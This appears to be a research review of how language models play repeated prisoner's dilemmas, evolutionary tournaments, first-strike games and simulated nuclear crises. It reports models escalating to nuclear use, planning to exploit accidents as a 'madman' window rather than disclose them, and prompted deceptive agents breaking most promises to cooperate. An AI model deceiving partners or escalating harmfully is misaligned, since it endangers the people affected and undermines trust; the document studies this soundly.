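None of these is a safe remedy yet. An invented history would also hide a real defector. The training examples were chosen for their style of reasoning, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so Mistral-7B may simply have learned to cooperate. Because it played copies of itself, its near-perfect scores don't show whether it would still retaliate against an exploiter. The experiment also didn't test how models handle a known error rate, since the defections came from the models' own choices.

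### How much depends on the prompt

All of these results assume that a model has a fairly stable way of playing. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, using a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. They gave each model a short persona describing a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, and presented it as plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. In separate tests, they changed how the prompt described the game, for example in terms of morality or risk, and how it laid out past moves.

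Two copies of GPT-5.2 playing each other cooperated 98% of the time when the persona was written in prose and 23% when it was written in bullet points. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points. Differences marked with an asterisk could easily be due to chance.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
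|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75 | 78 | 36 | 8 |
| Description of the game | 19 | 3 | 9* | 9 |
| Format of past moves | 6 | 3* | 14* | 1* |

Changing from prose to bullets had a larger effect on three of the four models when they played copies of themselves than when they played fixed opponents. For DeepSeek, the effect was smaller against a copy. The change shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 percentage points against fixed opponents and by 75 against a copy of itself. Retaliation probably explains much of the increase, since a format that makes one copy slightly more likely to defect also makes the other more likely to defect in return.

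Changing the content of a prompt also affects how often models cooperate. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to defecting almost always, so Claude would no longer count as a Forgiver. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that describing a dilemma as sharing between friends, rather than as business, raises cooperation by 31 percentage points. The estimate uses rates reconstructed from earlier publications rather than new experiments.

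An earlier paper by the same team, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), argues that researchers should claim no more than such checks support. A result for one prompt can suggest a hypothesis, but a claim about language models in general needs several prompts and several families of models. By this standard, "GPT-4o plays grim trigger" describes only how the model behaves with a particular prompt. Some findings are still useful. GPT-4's reluctance to forgive, for example, persisted through most of Akata and colleagues' changes of wording, although they did not vary the format of a persona.

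Even with a fixed prompt, a model's play only roughly matches a named strategy. Han and colleagues found that, in ten-round games, models departed from the simple strategy they most resembled in 7% to 21% of rounds, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano at the upper end. A partner that expects the simple strategy would see many of these departures as errors. Two such models could therefore start a feud even if both made the moves they intended and read each other's moves correctly.

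## Which strategies survive contests among language-model agents

How well a response to defection works depends on who else is playing. Researchers study this by having a population of agents play one another, then copying the agents that score well and removing others. The strategies that remain have survived selection in that population, though they might not survive in a different one.

### Strategies written in advance

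In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies in words instead of choosing one move at a time. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, and ChatGPT-4o turned them into code. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds with the standard payoffs. In the noisy matches, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

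The researchers tried three prompts. One described the game plainly, another also made the model criticise and rewrite its strategy, and the last presented the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation. The cooperative and neutral strategies were much alike. Most opened with cooperation and then played roughly tit-for-tat. The aggressive strategies usually opened with defection.

Each population had twelve agents, each with one of the three attitudes. For every match, an agent randomly drew one of its attitude's 25 strategies. After all the agents had played each other, the simulation copied one of them, with high scorers more likely to be chosen, and the copy replaced an agent picked at random. This continued until all twelve had the same attitude. This procedure is called a Moran process and, unlike the replicator dynamics, depends heavily on chance. If every attitude scored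 the same, each would take over with a probability equal to its starting share.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and ran each population 500 times instead of 100. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over under the plain prompt when the population started with either four agents of each attitude or eight aggressive agents and two of each other attitude.

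| Model | Equal start, no noise | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority, no noise | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| *Chance alone* | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

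Without noise, the aggressive attitude usually lost. From an equal start, the cooperative attitude won most often in ten of the newer study's twelve combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral attitude won most often in the other two.

Noise made aggressive takeovers more common in 35 of the two studies' 36 comparisons, but in 29 of the 36 noisy conditions, aggressive agents still took over less often than chance would predict. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies clearly beat chance, taking over in 77% of noisy runs that started with an aggressive majority when the prompt described a real situation.

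Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides aggression, because agents have less reason to retaliate against a defection that may be an accident. A narrower gap in scores may be another explanation. Among the strategies rewritten by ChatGPT-4o, noise lowered the aggressive agents' average from 2.47 to 2.37 points a round and the cooperative agents' from 2.84 to 2.53. Aggressive agents still earned less, but the gap shrank from 0.37 to 0.15 points. With a smaller gap, which strategies are copied depends more on luck, and the results move towards the starting shares.

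Cooperative strategies lose less to noise when they recover better from mistakes. Under the plain prompt, ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies averaged 2.62 points with one another in noisy matches, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's averaged 2.07. At this error rate, generous tit-for-tat averages 2.74 and plain tit-for-tat 2.25, so ChatGPT-4o's strategies fell between the two and Claude's fell below both. Claude's strategies averaged 2.51 when the prompt described a real situation.

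After Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticized and rewrote its own strategies, the aggressive ones became more successful, partly because they became less aggressive. They took over in 23% of noise-free runs from an equal start, up from 2%, and earned 2.43 points a round against each other, up from 1.00. The difference between the cooperation rates of the cooperative and aggressive sets fell from 56 percentage points to 16, so the aggressive survivors in these runs behaved much like the agents they replaced.

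Zúñiga Bolívar found that a model's provider predicted the results better than its generation did. This could reflect coding skill as well as disposition, because each provider's model coded its own strategies. The ranking of providers also varies between studies. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four newer models, but OpenAI's model ranked below Anthropic's and Google's in an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, which used older models and a different game. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, a 2026 study of hundreds of agents by Willis and others found that newer models led to worse outcomes for the group. It is unclear whether the larger population or the different method of selection explains this.

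### Models that choose each move

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, had the models play directly and explain every move. Their seven tournaments produced almost 32,000 decisions. All the models were small or are now old: GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash in two tournaments, and GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the other five, with Claude 3 Haiku added in the last. No moves were reversed, so the tournaments tested responses only to real defections.

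The first six began with 24 players, two each of two language models and ten classical strategies. After every player had met every other, the researchers updated the population with this rule:

next number = present number × (the strategy's average score ÷ the average across strategies)².

They rounded the result, adjusted the total back to 24 and repeated the process until the fifth population had played. They also varied the chance that a match would end after each round. The table covers the five tournaments with the newer models. "Forgave" means that a model cooperated in the round after only its partner had defected.

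| Chance of ending each round | GPT-4o mini forgave | Gemini 2.5 Flash forgave | GPT-4o mini, copies at start and end | Gemini 2.5 Flash, copies at start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 3% | 2 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
| 25% | 19% | 2% | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| 75% | 17% (few cases) | 0% | 2 → 0 | 2 → 16 |
| 10%, random player added each time | 23% | 11% | 2 → 2 | 2 → 3 |
| 10%, mostly language models | 47% | 9% | 4 → 3 | 4 → 6 |

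In the harshest population, matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round. This made the discount factor 0.25, too low for the threat of retaliation to support cooperation. Gemini cooperated in 2% of its moves and spread to two-thirds of the population, while GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% and died out by the third population. Besides Gemini, the only survivor was suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with a defection.

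The models treated the length of the game differently in their explanations. Gemini usually mentioned the chance of ending and defected. In the one sampled case where it mentioned the time horizon and still cooperated, it had miscalculated the average match as four rounds instead of 1.33. Payne and Alloui-Cros take mistakes like this as evidence that the written reasoning influenced the choice. GPT-4o mini acknowledged the 75% chance of ending in one explanation but still cooperated to build trust.

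In the last tournament, three language models played a random player and a Bayesian program that estimates which simple strategy its opponent is using. Claude 3 Haiku forgave 63% of defections, more than either of the other models, and grew from four copies to five. It also resumed cooperating after 65% of its own successful defections, compared with 32% for GPT-4o mini and 16% for Gemini. Forgiveness did less harm here because most opponents were cooperative, and the random player, which was not, had disappeared by the fourth population.

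Payne and Alloui-Cros describe a 25% chance of ending as a "sweet spot" because the population with the newer models did not change. Rounding may explain the lack of change. A strategy with two copies gains a third copy only if it scores about 12% above average, and loses one only if it scores about 13% below average. Rounding removes the effect of smaller advantages, however long they last. The researchers also ran each tournament only once, so a difference of one or two copies could be luck.

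The tournament with a random player added each time comes closest to testing noise. The Bayesian program and a version of generous tit-for-tat that forgives 10% of defections did best, with four copies each. Both language models forgave more often than in the comparable tournament without added random players. But as in Fontana and colleagues' experiment, forgiving an opponent that defects at random gains nothing.

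### A larger field of classical strategies

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) reports a larger contest, without selection, in which language models played against 240 classical strategies. Games either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The models matched or outperformed the best classical strategies. They tended to cooperate first, retaliate against defection and sometimes forgive. Their advantage grew more slowly against strategies that adapted to them.

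The contest neither copied the winners nor flipped moves to simulate errors, so the results don't show which players would have lasted or how they would have handled errors. Counting wins is also a poor way to judge cooperation, because a player can win matches by exploiting its partners. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has, yet it won Axelrod's tournaments on total points.

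Singh and colleagues also switched the opponent's strategy partway through some games. They report that the models took 3.7 rounds to adjust and ten human participants took 5.4, but elsewhere in the paper they write that the models adapted more slowly than people.

### Higher stakes in theory and in practice

Han and colleagues compared language models with an evolutionary prediction. They multiplied all the payoffs by a factor λ between 0.01 and 1,000. In the replicator dynamics, this changes only the speed of evolution. In a finite population whose members imitate one another, it can also change the outcome. In their model of 100 agents, one agent copies another with probability

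1/(1 + e^(−0.1λd)),

where d is the other agent's lead in average points per round before scaling. If the lead is 1 point, the probability is 50% at λ = 0.01, 52.5% at λ = 1 and almost 100% at λ = 100. Higher stakes therefore make agents copy the better scorer more reliably.

The agents could play always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift in ten-round games. At λ = 1, always-defect's long-run share is 28% without errors, 61% when 5% of moves are mistakes and 80% when 10% are. Without errors, a defector outscores tit-for-tat only in the first round. But if the defector cooperates by accident, tit-for-tat cooperates in the next round and the defector exploits it again.

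Han and colleagues then had five models, all available in 2026, play against copies of themselves at the same payoff scales. The table compares always-defect's predicted share with the share of the models' games in which play most resembled that strategy.

| Payoffs multiplied by | Theory, with 5% errors | Five models together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 27% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 45% | 27% |
| 1 | 61% | 28% |
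| 10 | 97% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 28% |

Across all the models combined, cooperation rose from 48% of moves at the smallest payoff scale to 60% at the largest. Two models accounted for most of the change. The share of games resembling always-defect fell from 67% to 9% for Grok 4.20 and from 46% to 18% for GPT-5.4 Nano, but rose slightly for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3. Nearly all of the combined fall came as the payoff scaling factor rose from 0.01 to 0.25, so the models may have been responding to unusually small decimals in the prompt rather than to higher stakes.

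The strategy labels are approximate too. Han and colleagues first checked which of the four strategies matched all ten of a model's moves. If exactly one matched, they used that label. If several matched, they used a neural network to choose among them, and if none did, the network chose from all four. They had trained the network on simulated games, half of them with a 5% error rate. It identified the right strategy in 98% of similar games, 94% of games with a 10% error rate and 81% of games with a 20% error rate.

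The approach builds on *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), in which Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues trained classifiers on simulated games to label the play of older models. In the newer study, about 95% of the tit-for-tat labels and 97% of the win-stay, lose-shift labels came from games that matched none of the four strategies exactly. The network also had no label for grim trigger or generous tit-for-tat, so it had to give any such play another label.

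The models also made decisions differently from the theory. Reciprocity means responding to what the partner did, but each of the five models' moves depended more on its own last move than on its partner's. Qwen3 cooperated 80% of the time when told it was selfish and 7% when told it was cooperative. The prompt described two suspects under interrogation, so Qwen3 may have taken "cooperative" to mean helping the police.

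The mismatch doesn't refute the evolutionary model, because that model predicts which strategies spread when agents copy better scorers, and Han and colleagues' language models never copied anyone. Their games also had no added errors. The prediction could still hold for agents that do copy successful rivals. For a language model already in use, testing it with the relevant prompt and payoffs is a better guide.

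### Does survival mean stability?

Evolutionary stability is a stricter test than surviving a tournament, because a common strategy must resist any small group of newcomers. Neither Willis and colleagues nor Zúñiga Bolívar started a population with a large cooperative majority and a few aggressive agents, but Willis and colleagues' payoffs allow a rough check. In their noisy matches, an aggressive agent always earned less against cooperative agents than cooperative agents earned with one another. With ChatGPT-4o's plain prompt, the aggressive agent scored 2.17 and the cooperative agents 2.62. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rewritten strategies, the scores were 2.02 and 2.05, so the cooperative majority would barely have resisted the aggressive agents.

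The same check explains why noise made aggression less successful in one case. Without noise, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive agents earned 1.81 points against each other under the plain prompt, while a cooperative newcomer earned 1.55 against them. With noise, the aggressive agents earned 1.52 and the newcomer 1.69. Noise therefore let cooperators invade an aggressive population that they could not invade without it.

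Other invaders might have been more dangerous. Each agent drew a new strategy for every match, so selection acted on the average score of 25 strategies and could not favour the best exploiter among them. Willis and colleagues chose this design to study the typical behaviour that a prompt produces. If agents could copy individual strategies, one effective exploiter might spread even though aggressive strategies score badly on average.

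A strategy's success also depends on the other players. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments with a 10% chance of ending, grim trigger grew from two copies to five alongside the older language models but stayed at two alongside the newer ones. The classical strategies were the same in both, though chance may also have contributed to the difference.

Developers choose which models to train and release, and users choose among them for reasons such as price, accuracy and convenience, rather than points in a prisoner's dilemma. A model that forgives too much could spread because people like working with it. Payoffs could still matter indirectly, since a company has reason to replace a purchasing agent that keeps getting cheated. But the company would first have to notice the losses and trace them to how the agent responds to defection.

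A developer's update can also give a new disposition to every copy of a deployed model at once, even if that disposition would never have spread by earning more points. In the Moran process, by contrast, a new disposition has to spread one agent at a time and may die out while it is rare.

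## Whether language models attack first, and how they treat accidents

A model's disposition matters most when it can't correct a mistake in a later round. In the games in the last two sections, a model that cooperated with a partner that defected lost a few points and could retaliate in the next round. Other researchers have put models in games where an attack ends the relationship or can decide a war.

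In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run eight invented nations. On each turn, a nation chose up to three of 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to nuclear launch. All five models escalated, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons, and some justified their actions with arguments about deterrence and first strikes. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) reports that the most escalatory model was the only one not trained on human feedback. The other four models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2.

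A separate language model described the consequences of each nation's moves. Matlin (2026) warns in *Position* that a model in this role can itself add escalation. Two experiments from 2026 avoid this problem by using fixed rules instead.

### Attacks in the first period

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had copies of the same model choose in each period between attacking and doing nothing. Any attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes but gave no point values. From best to worst, the outcomes were attacking an opponent that did nothing, peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacked. The game lasted at most ten periods, but the agents didn't know the limit.

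Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time by adding a third agent, telling the agents there would be exactly ten periods, or letting them send messages. Each of four models played each version 20 times, for a total of 320 games. The table shows how many ended in war.

| | Two agents | Three agents | Known last period | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
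| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All models | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

In the basic two-agent version, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period, before the agents had any evidence about each other. No misread move or accident could have caused those 51 wars, so the agents' reasons for attacking came from the rules and their own expectations.

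Both agents attacked in 27 of the 52 wars. In the other 25, one agent attacked a copy of itself that had chosen peace. This is almost exactly the split we would expect if each copy decided independently, with GPT-5 attacking about 78% of the time, Gemini 68% and GPT-5 Mini 50%.

Adding a third agent makes war more likely even if no agent becomes more suspicious, because one attack is enough to start it. At the attack rates above, this effect alone would raise the share of games ending in war from 65% to about 71%. The actual share was 81.3%, and Claude Sonnet accounts for most of the difference. It never attacked in the basic two-agent version, but 30% of its three-agent games ended in war.

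All 80 games with a known last period ended in war, 60 of them in the first period. Gemini's written reasoning went backwards from period 10 to period 1 and ended with the conclusion that it should attack at once. Messages made war less common, but agents could read them only from the second period onwards, and 33 of the 34 remaining wars had begun by then. The drop therefore came from having a way to talk, not from reading the other agent's messages.

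### Fear or temptation

GPT-5 explained one of its first-period attacks by writing that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". This is maximin reasoning, which picks the action whose worst result is the least bad. The worst result of attacking is mutual attack, which ranks third, while the worst result of doing nothing ranks last. This rule doesn't depend on how likely the other agent is to attack, so an agent that follows it has no suspicion threshold and attacks even when the risk is tiny. Claude Sonnet, given the same rules, did nothing in the first period "to signal cooperation". It later reasoned that attacking would give up a continuing series of second-best outcomes for a single best one.

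Chupilkin sorted the agents' private explanations by their wording. In the basic version, 27.9% were about precaution or pre-emption, and 50.8% were about the value of cooperating when the end is unknown. These shares are weak evidence of why agents attacked, because about five-sixths of the explanations came from games in which nobody attacked. A peaceful game produced twenty explanations, while a war in the first period produced only two. Much of the language about pre-emption must therefore have come from peaceful games.

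The ranking of outcomes also makes it hard to tell whether an agent attacks out of fear or temptation. Chupilkin's ranking puts a successful attack above peace, as in a prisoner's dilemma, so an agent certain that its opponent was peaceful could still gain by attacking. Schelling's homeowner and burglar, by contrast, both like peace best. In a three-agent game, GPT-5 gave both motives, reasoning that attacking would bring its best outcome if the others did nothing and avoid its worst if they attacked.

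Simunovic and colleagues separated the two motives by giving some people a partner who couldn't attack. Chupilkin's experiment doesn't include a version with such a partner, or one in which peace is the top-ranked outcome.

Repetition should make restraint more attractive, but how much depends on how an agent reads the prompt. Suppose the ranking stands for 5, 3, 1 and 0 points in each period, the points add up, and the opponent will attack either at once or never. Doing nothing throughout then beats attacking at once in an n-period game if the chance p of an attack satisfies

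3n(1 − p) ≥ 5(1 − p) + p.

p can be as high as 50% in a game of two periods and 96% in a game of ten. An agent that expected a long game would have to be nearly certain of an attack before striking first. But agents aren't told that points add up across periods. An agent could equally take the ranking to describe how the whole game ends, in which case it should attack however much it trusts its opponent. Some first-period attacks may therefore come from the ambiguous prompt rather than from distrust.

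Chupilkin also used only one wording for each version, although Ye and colleagues found that a prompt's format alone can greatly change how often a model cooperates. The differences between versions are better evidence than the war rates. A third agent and a known last period made war more common for all four models, and messages made it less common for every model that had started any wars without them.

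### A simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played every rival six times and a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the other's move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The thirty actions ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on the other side's cities.

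Models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, in 95% of games. Only Gemini deliberately chose an all-out attack, and it did so once. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of choices.

The 95% figure is the share of games in which a nuclear weapon was used at least once, and each game offered many chances to use one. The games had 329 turns in total and two players each, so the average game contained about 31 decisions. If each decision had a 10% chance of leading to nuclear use, 96% of games would include at least one case.

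Opponents seldom backed down after nuclear moves. They de-escalated after 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which starts with an announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration. For actions at or above tactical nuclear use, Payne's paper gives 18% in one place and 4 out of 28 cases (14%) in another, while his summary for King's College London, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), gives 25%. Payne gives no matching figure for milder actions, so it is unclear whether nuclear moves made opponents more or less likely to de-escalate.

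### Rules that reward escalation

The victory rules may explain much of this. On each turn, the side that escalated more generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game outright. A model that conceded while its opponent escalated lost territory immediately. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate earn 3 points each per round, but Payne's players could win territory only at each other's expense.

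The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, Payne warned the player that it would lose its allies if it backed down. The prompt for the first-strike scenario included the sentence "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". One side's briefing also described the opposing leader's risk tolerance as dangerously high. Payne therefore gave the models reasons to suspect their opponents, whereas Chupilkin's agents received no information about their opponent's intentions.

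These instructions didn't fully determine what the models did. Gemini launched its deliberate all-out attack on the fourth turn of a first-strike game. Claude opened another first-strike game by returning its forces to their original positions. It reasoned that the intelligence about an imminent attack might be wrong, and that acting on this intelligence could start the war Claude was trying to prevent. Claude later escalated and won that game.

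GPT-5.2 changed most when there was a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. The median of its most extreme action in each game rose from moving tactical nuclear weapons forward to somewhere between threatening the enemy's cities and preparing to strike them. Chupilkin's agents also fought more when they knew when the game would end. Chupilkin changed only the deadline, though, while Payne's deadline games also used different scenarios, including the first-strike one and one in which defeat meant the fall of the regime.

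Researchers disagree about where the escalation comes from. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes it to the models' training text. Published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and far less of it covers how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence requires it. Panda and Reddie also argue that games between models provide evidence about language models, not about how people would act in a crisis.

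League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the rules of the game cause the escalation instead. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they ran their own simulated crisis between two nuclear powers, in which the models set their own goals and described their moves freely. The two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided it again after League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

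The instruction was the main change between the peaceful games and the nuclear one, so this is direct evidence that goals matter, though it comes from only a few runs of each version. League and Dawson also point out that their games differed from Payne's in both the goals and the lack of a fixed list of actions, so they can't tell which difference kept the peace. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario that vary the two separately.

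A larger test of newer models found less willingness to use nuclear weapons, but it used single questions instead of games. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, what a state should do in 76 escalation scenarios. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, and nearly all of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended using them more often than any other model, in 1.9% of answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

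Single answers were unreliable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times with the options in random order, the models gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three of the eight models choose nuclear options more often. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. Given this variability, Payne's 21 games are too few to establish how each model consistently behaves, and newer models have since replaced all three.

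### Accidents that only one side knows about

Payne also built accidents into the game. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation could replace it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. The chance was 5% if the model had just rated the risk of miscalculation as low, 10% if medium and 15% if high. The simulation told the model that the change was an accident, but the model's opponent saw only the resulting action. These are implementation errors that always make a move more aggressive.

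Accidents happened on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games. There was roughly one accident for every six nuclear-level actions, so the models probably rated the risk as high most of the time.

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out attacks were accidents, but each followed an extreme choice. In one game it had chosen a final warning before a strategic strike, one step below all-out war. In the other it had chosen several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the simulation moved this up three steps. Each attack ended its game, so neither shows how an opponent would respond to an accident on that scale.

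The prompts suggested that the models consider telling their opponent about an accident, but none ever did. Some planned to use accidents to their advantage instead. GPT-5.2 wrote that an accident "provides a 'madman' window", because its opponent might now see it as unpredictable. After another accident, Gemini wrote, "I will leverage this 'madman' perception to solidify my territorial gains". Claude once expressed concern that an accident had revealed its reluctance to escalate on purpose.

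In Ufeoshi and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, newer versions of GPT and Gemini almost always apologised after defecting. The rules probably account for part of the contrast with Payne's game. An apology can restore a partnership that benefits both sides, but Payne's players had none to restore and could gain territory by frightening each other.

Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 concluded that Claude was unreliable and inclined to escalate. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining other people's actions by their character and overlooking their circumstances.

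That judgement may be too harsh. Claude went further than it had announced in 70% of its middle-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones, but accidents could affect at most about 15% of these actions. At most about a quarter of the escalations can therefore have been accidental, so an opponent that assumed Claude meant them would usually have been right.

Payne's results don't show how much escalation the accidents caused. All 21 games used the accident rule, and comparing the 18 games that had accidents with the three that didn't would be misleading. Accidents could happen only after a model had chosen a nuclear-level action, and they were more likely when it already thought the risk was high, so the tensest games would have had the most accidents anyway. A fair test would replay the same scenarios with the accidents switched off. It could also compare how opponents respond to accidental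 and deliberate moves at the same level. The two look identical to the opponent, so any difference would have to come from what the model did after its accident.

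## Whether messages, contracts and reputation undo a misreading

None of Payne's models told an opponent that an escalation was an accident, and the opponent would have had little reason to believe it. If agents could prove which defections were accidental, even grim trigger would do well, because players could ignore accidents and permanently punish only deliberate defections. With 1% of moves misfiring, two such players would average 2.99 points a round, compared with 1.03 for ordinary grim trigger and 2.97 for generous tit-for-tat. The choice between forgiving and punishing matters so much because agents usually can't prove that a defection was accidental. Several experiments from 2026 test whether messages, contracts or reputation can make up for this lack of proof.

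### Two agents out of step

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube had copies of Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, play the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. Games lasted 30 rounds, but they told the players in the prompt that the chance of another round was only 70%. Implementation errors reversed 10% of moves, and they warned both players that either might occasionally act unintentionally.

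Each agent had one of three hidden personas. Neutral agents maximised their own payoff. Benevolent agents gave their partner's payoff the same weight as their own and avoided deceit, but would defend their score against exploitation. Deceptive agents gave their own payoff more weight and could mislead their partner. Every pairing played 15 games with messages and 15 without.

In one silent game, two neutral agents cooperated until round 6, when one defected to test the other. They then retaliated in turn, as two tit-for-tat players do after an error. By round 20, each had concluded that the other "is unlikely to return to a cooperative strategy", and both defected in every remaining round.

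In a game with messages, two neutral agents both defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it was defecting but added, "I hope we can both cooperate moving forward". Both cooperated in round 18 and mostly kept cooperating until the end. Across all their games, neutral agents resumed cooperating after mutual defection 22% of the time with messages, compared with 9% without. The confidence intervals, 18–27% and 5–14%, don't overlap, but even with messages these agents kept defecting almost four times out of five.

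The message in that game helped because both agents wanted to cooperate again and needed to do so in the same round, though it didn't prove why anyone had defected. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that cheap talk, meaning free and non-binding messages, can't solve a one-off dilemma, since defecting still gives a higher payoff whatever anyone has promised. In a repeated game, cooperation can already be an equilibrium, and talk can help players return to it. Being able to talk also made first strikes less common in Chupilkin's games.

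### What a cheater can say

An apology is easy to write, so a cheater can send the same one as an honest agent. Suppose one partner in ten is a cheater that defects in 90% of rounds, while the others defect only by accident, in 10%. After one defection, the chance that the partner is a cheater is 50%. If both kinds of partner always apologise and call it an accident, the apology leaves that chance at 50%. A second defection in the next round raises it to 90%, whatever the partner writes. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) likewise concludes from models of guilt that apology works only if it is hard to fake, requires a sacrifice, or both, because otherwise fake apologisers exploit those who trust them.

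Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, while neutral agents broke 1.1% and benevolent agents none. Deceptive agents promised to cooperate in 1,261 rounds, and noise reversed a sincere promise in only 25 of them. A partner that accepted "it was an accident" from such an agent would almost always have been wrong. The prompt invited these agents to deceive, so the 84% doesn't measure how often the model would lie without encouragement.

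### Which agents gain from messages

To see which personas would last, Tirapongprasert and colleagues put the average payoffs from their games into the replicator dynamics. They had only 15 games for each pairing, so they resampled the games at random 2,000 times and repeated the calculation each time. Without messages, a population of neutral agents could resist small groups of the other two types in 86% of these samples, and a population of deceptive agents could do so in 26%. These figures add up to more than 100% because more than one type can be stable in the same sample. With messages, deceptive agents died out, and a population of benevolent agents was stable in 70% of samples.

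This result is less reassuring than it seems, because benevolent agents do worse together than neutral ones. In the paper's payoff table, which fits the outcome with messages, two benevolent agents average 1.90 points a round and two neutral agents 2.33. When the two types meet, the benevolent agent earns 2.34 and the neutral agent 1.84. At these payoffs, the half-point gap means that the benevolent agent exploited the neutral one more often than the reverse, by 10% of all rounds. The benevolent agent's moves most resembled a harsher version of tit-for-tat, so selection favoured an agent that was described as benevolent but retaliated quickly. Two generous tit-for-tat players would average 2.74 at the same error rate without messages.

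Messages helped deceivers in a four-player game. In each round, every agent either harvested apples or cleaned up pollution. Harvesters shared the crop and cleaners got nothing, but pollution built up and the crop shrank unless about two agents cleaned each round. The table shows average payoffs per round when one newcomer joined three benevolent agents.

| Newcomer | Newcomer, no messages | Newcomer, messages | Each resident, no messages | Each resident, messages |
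|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 3.76 | 7.13 | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Neutral | 4.03 | 1.50 | 1.72 | 2.39 |

In 43% of the rounds in which it harvested, the deceptive newcomer had promised to clean. The residents cleaned more often when they could exchange messages, and the newcomer took most of the benefit. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can stop cooperating with just the partner that lied, but here the residents could punish the liar only by letting the pollution ruin everyone's harvest. The neutral newcomer never made a false promise to clean, and messages protected the residents from it.

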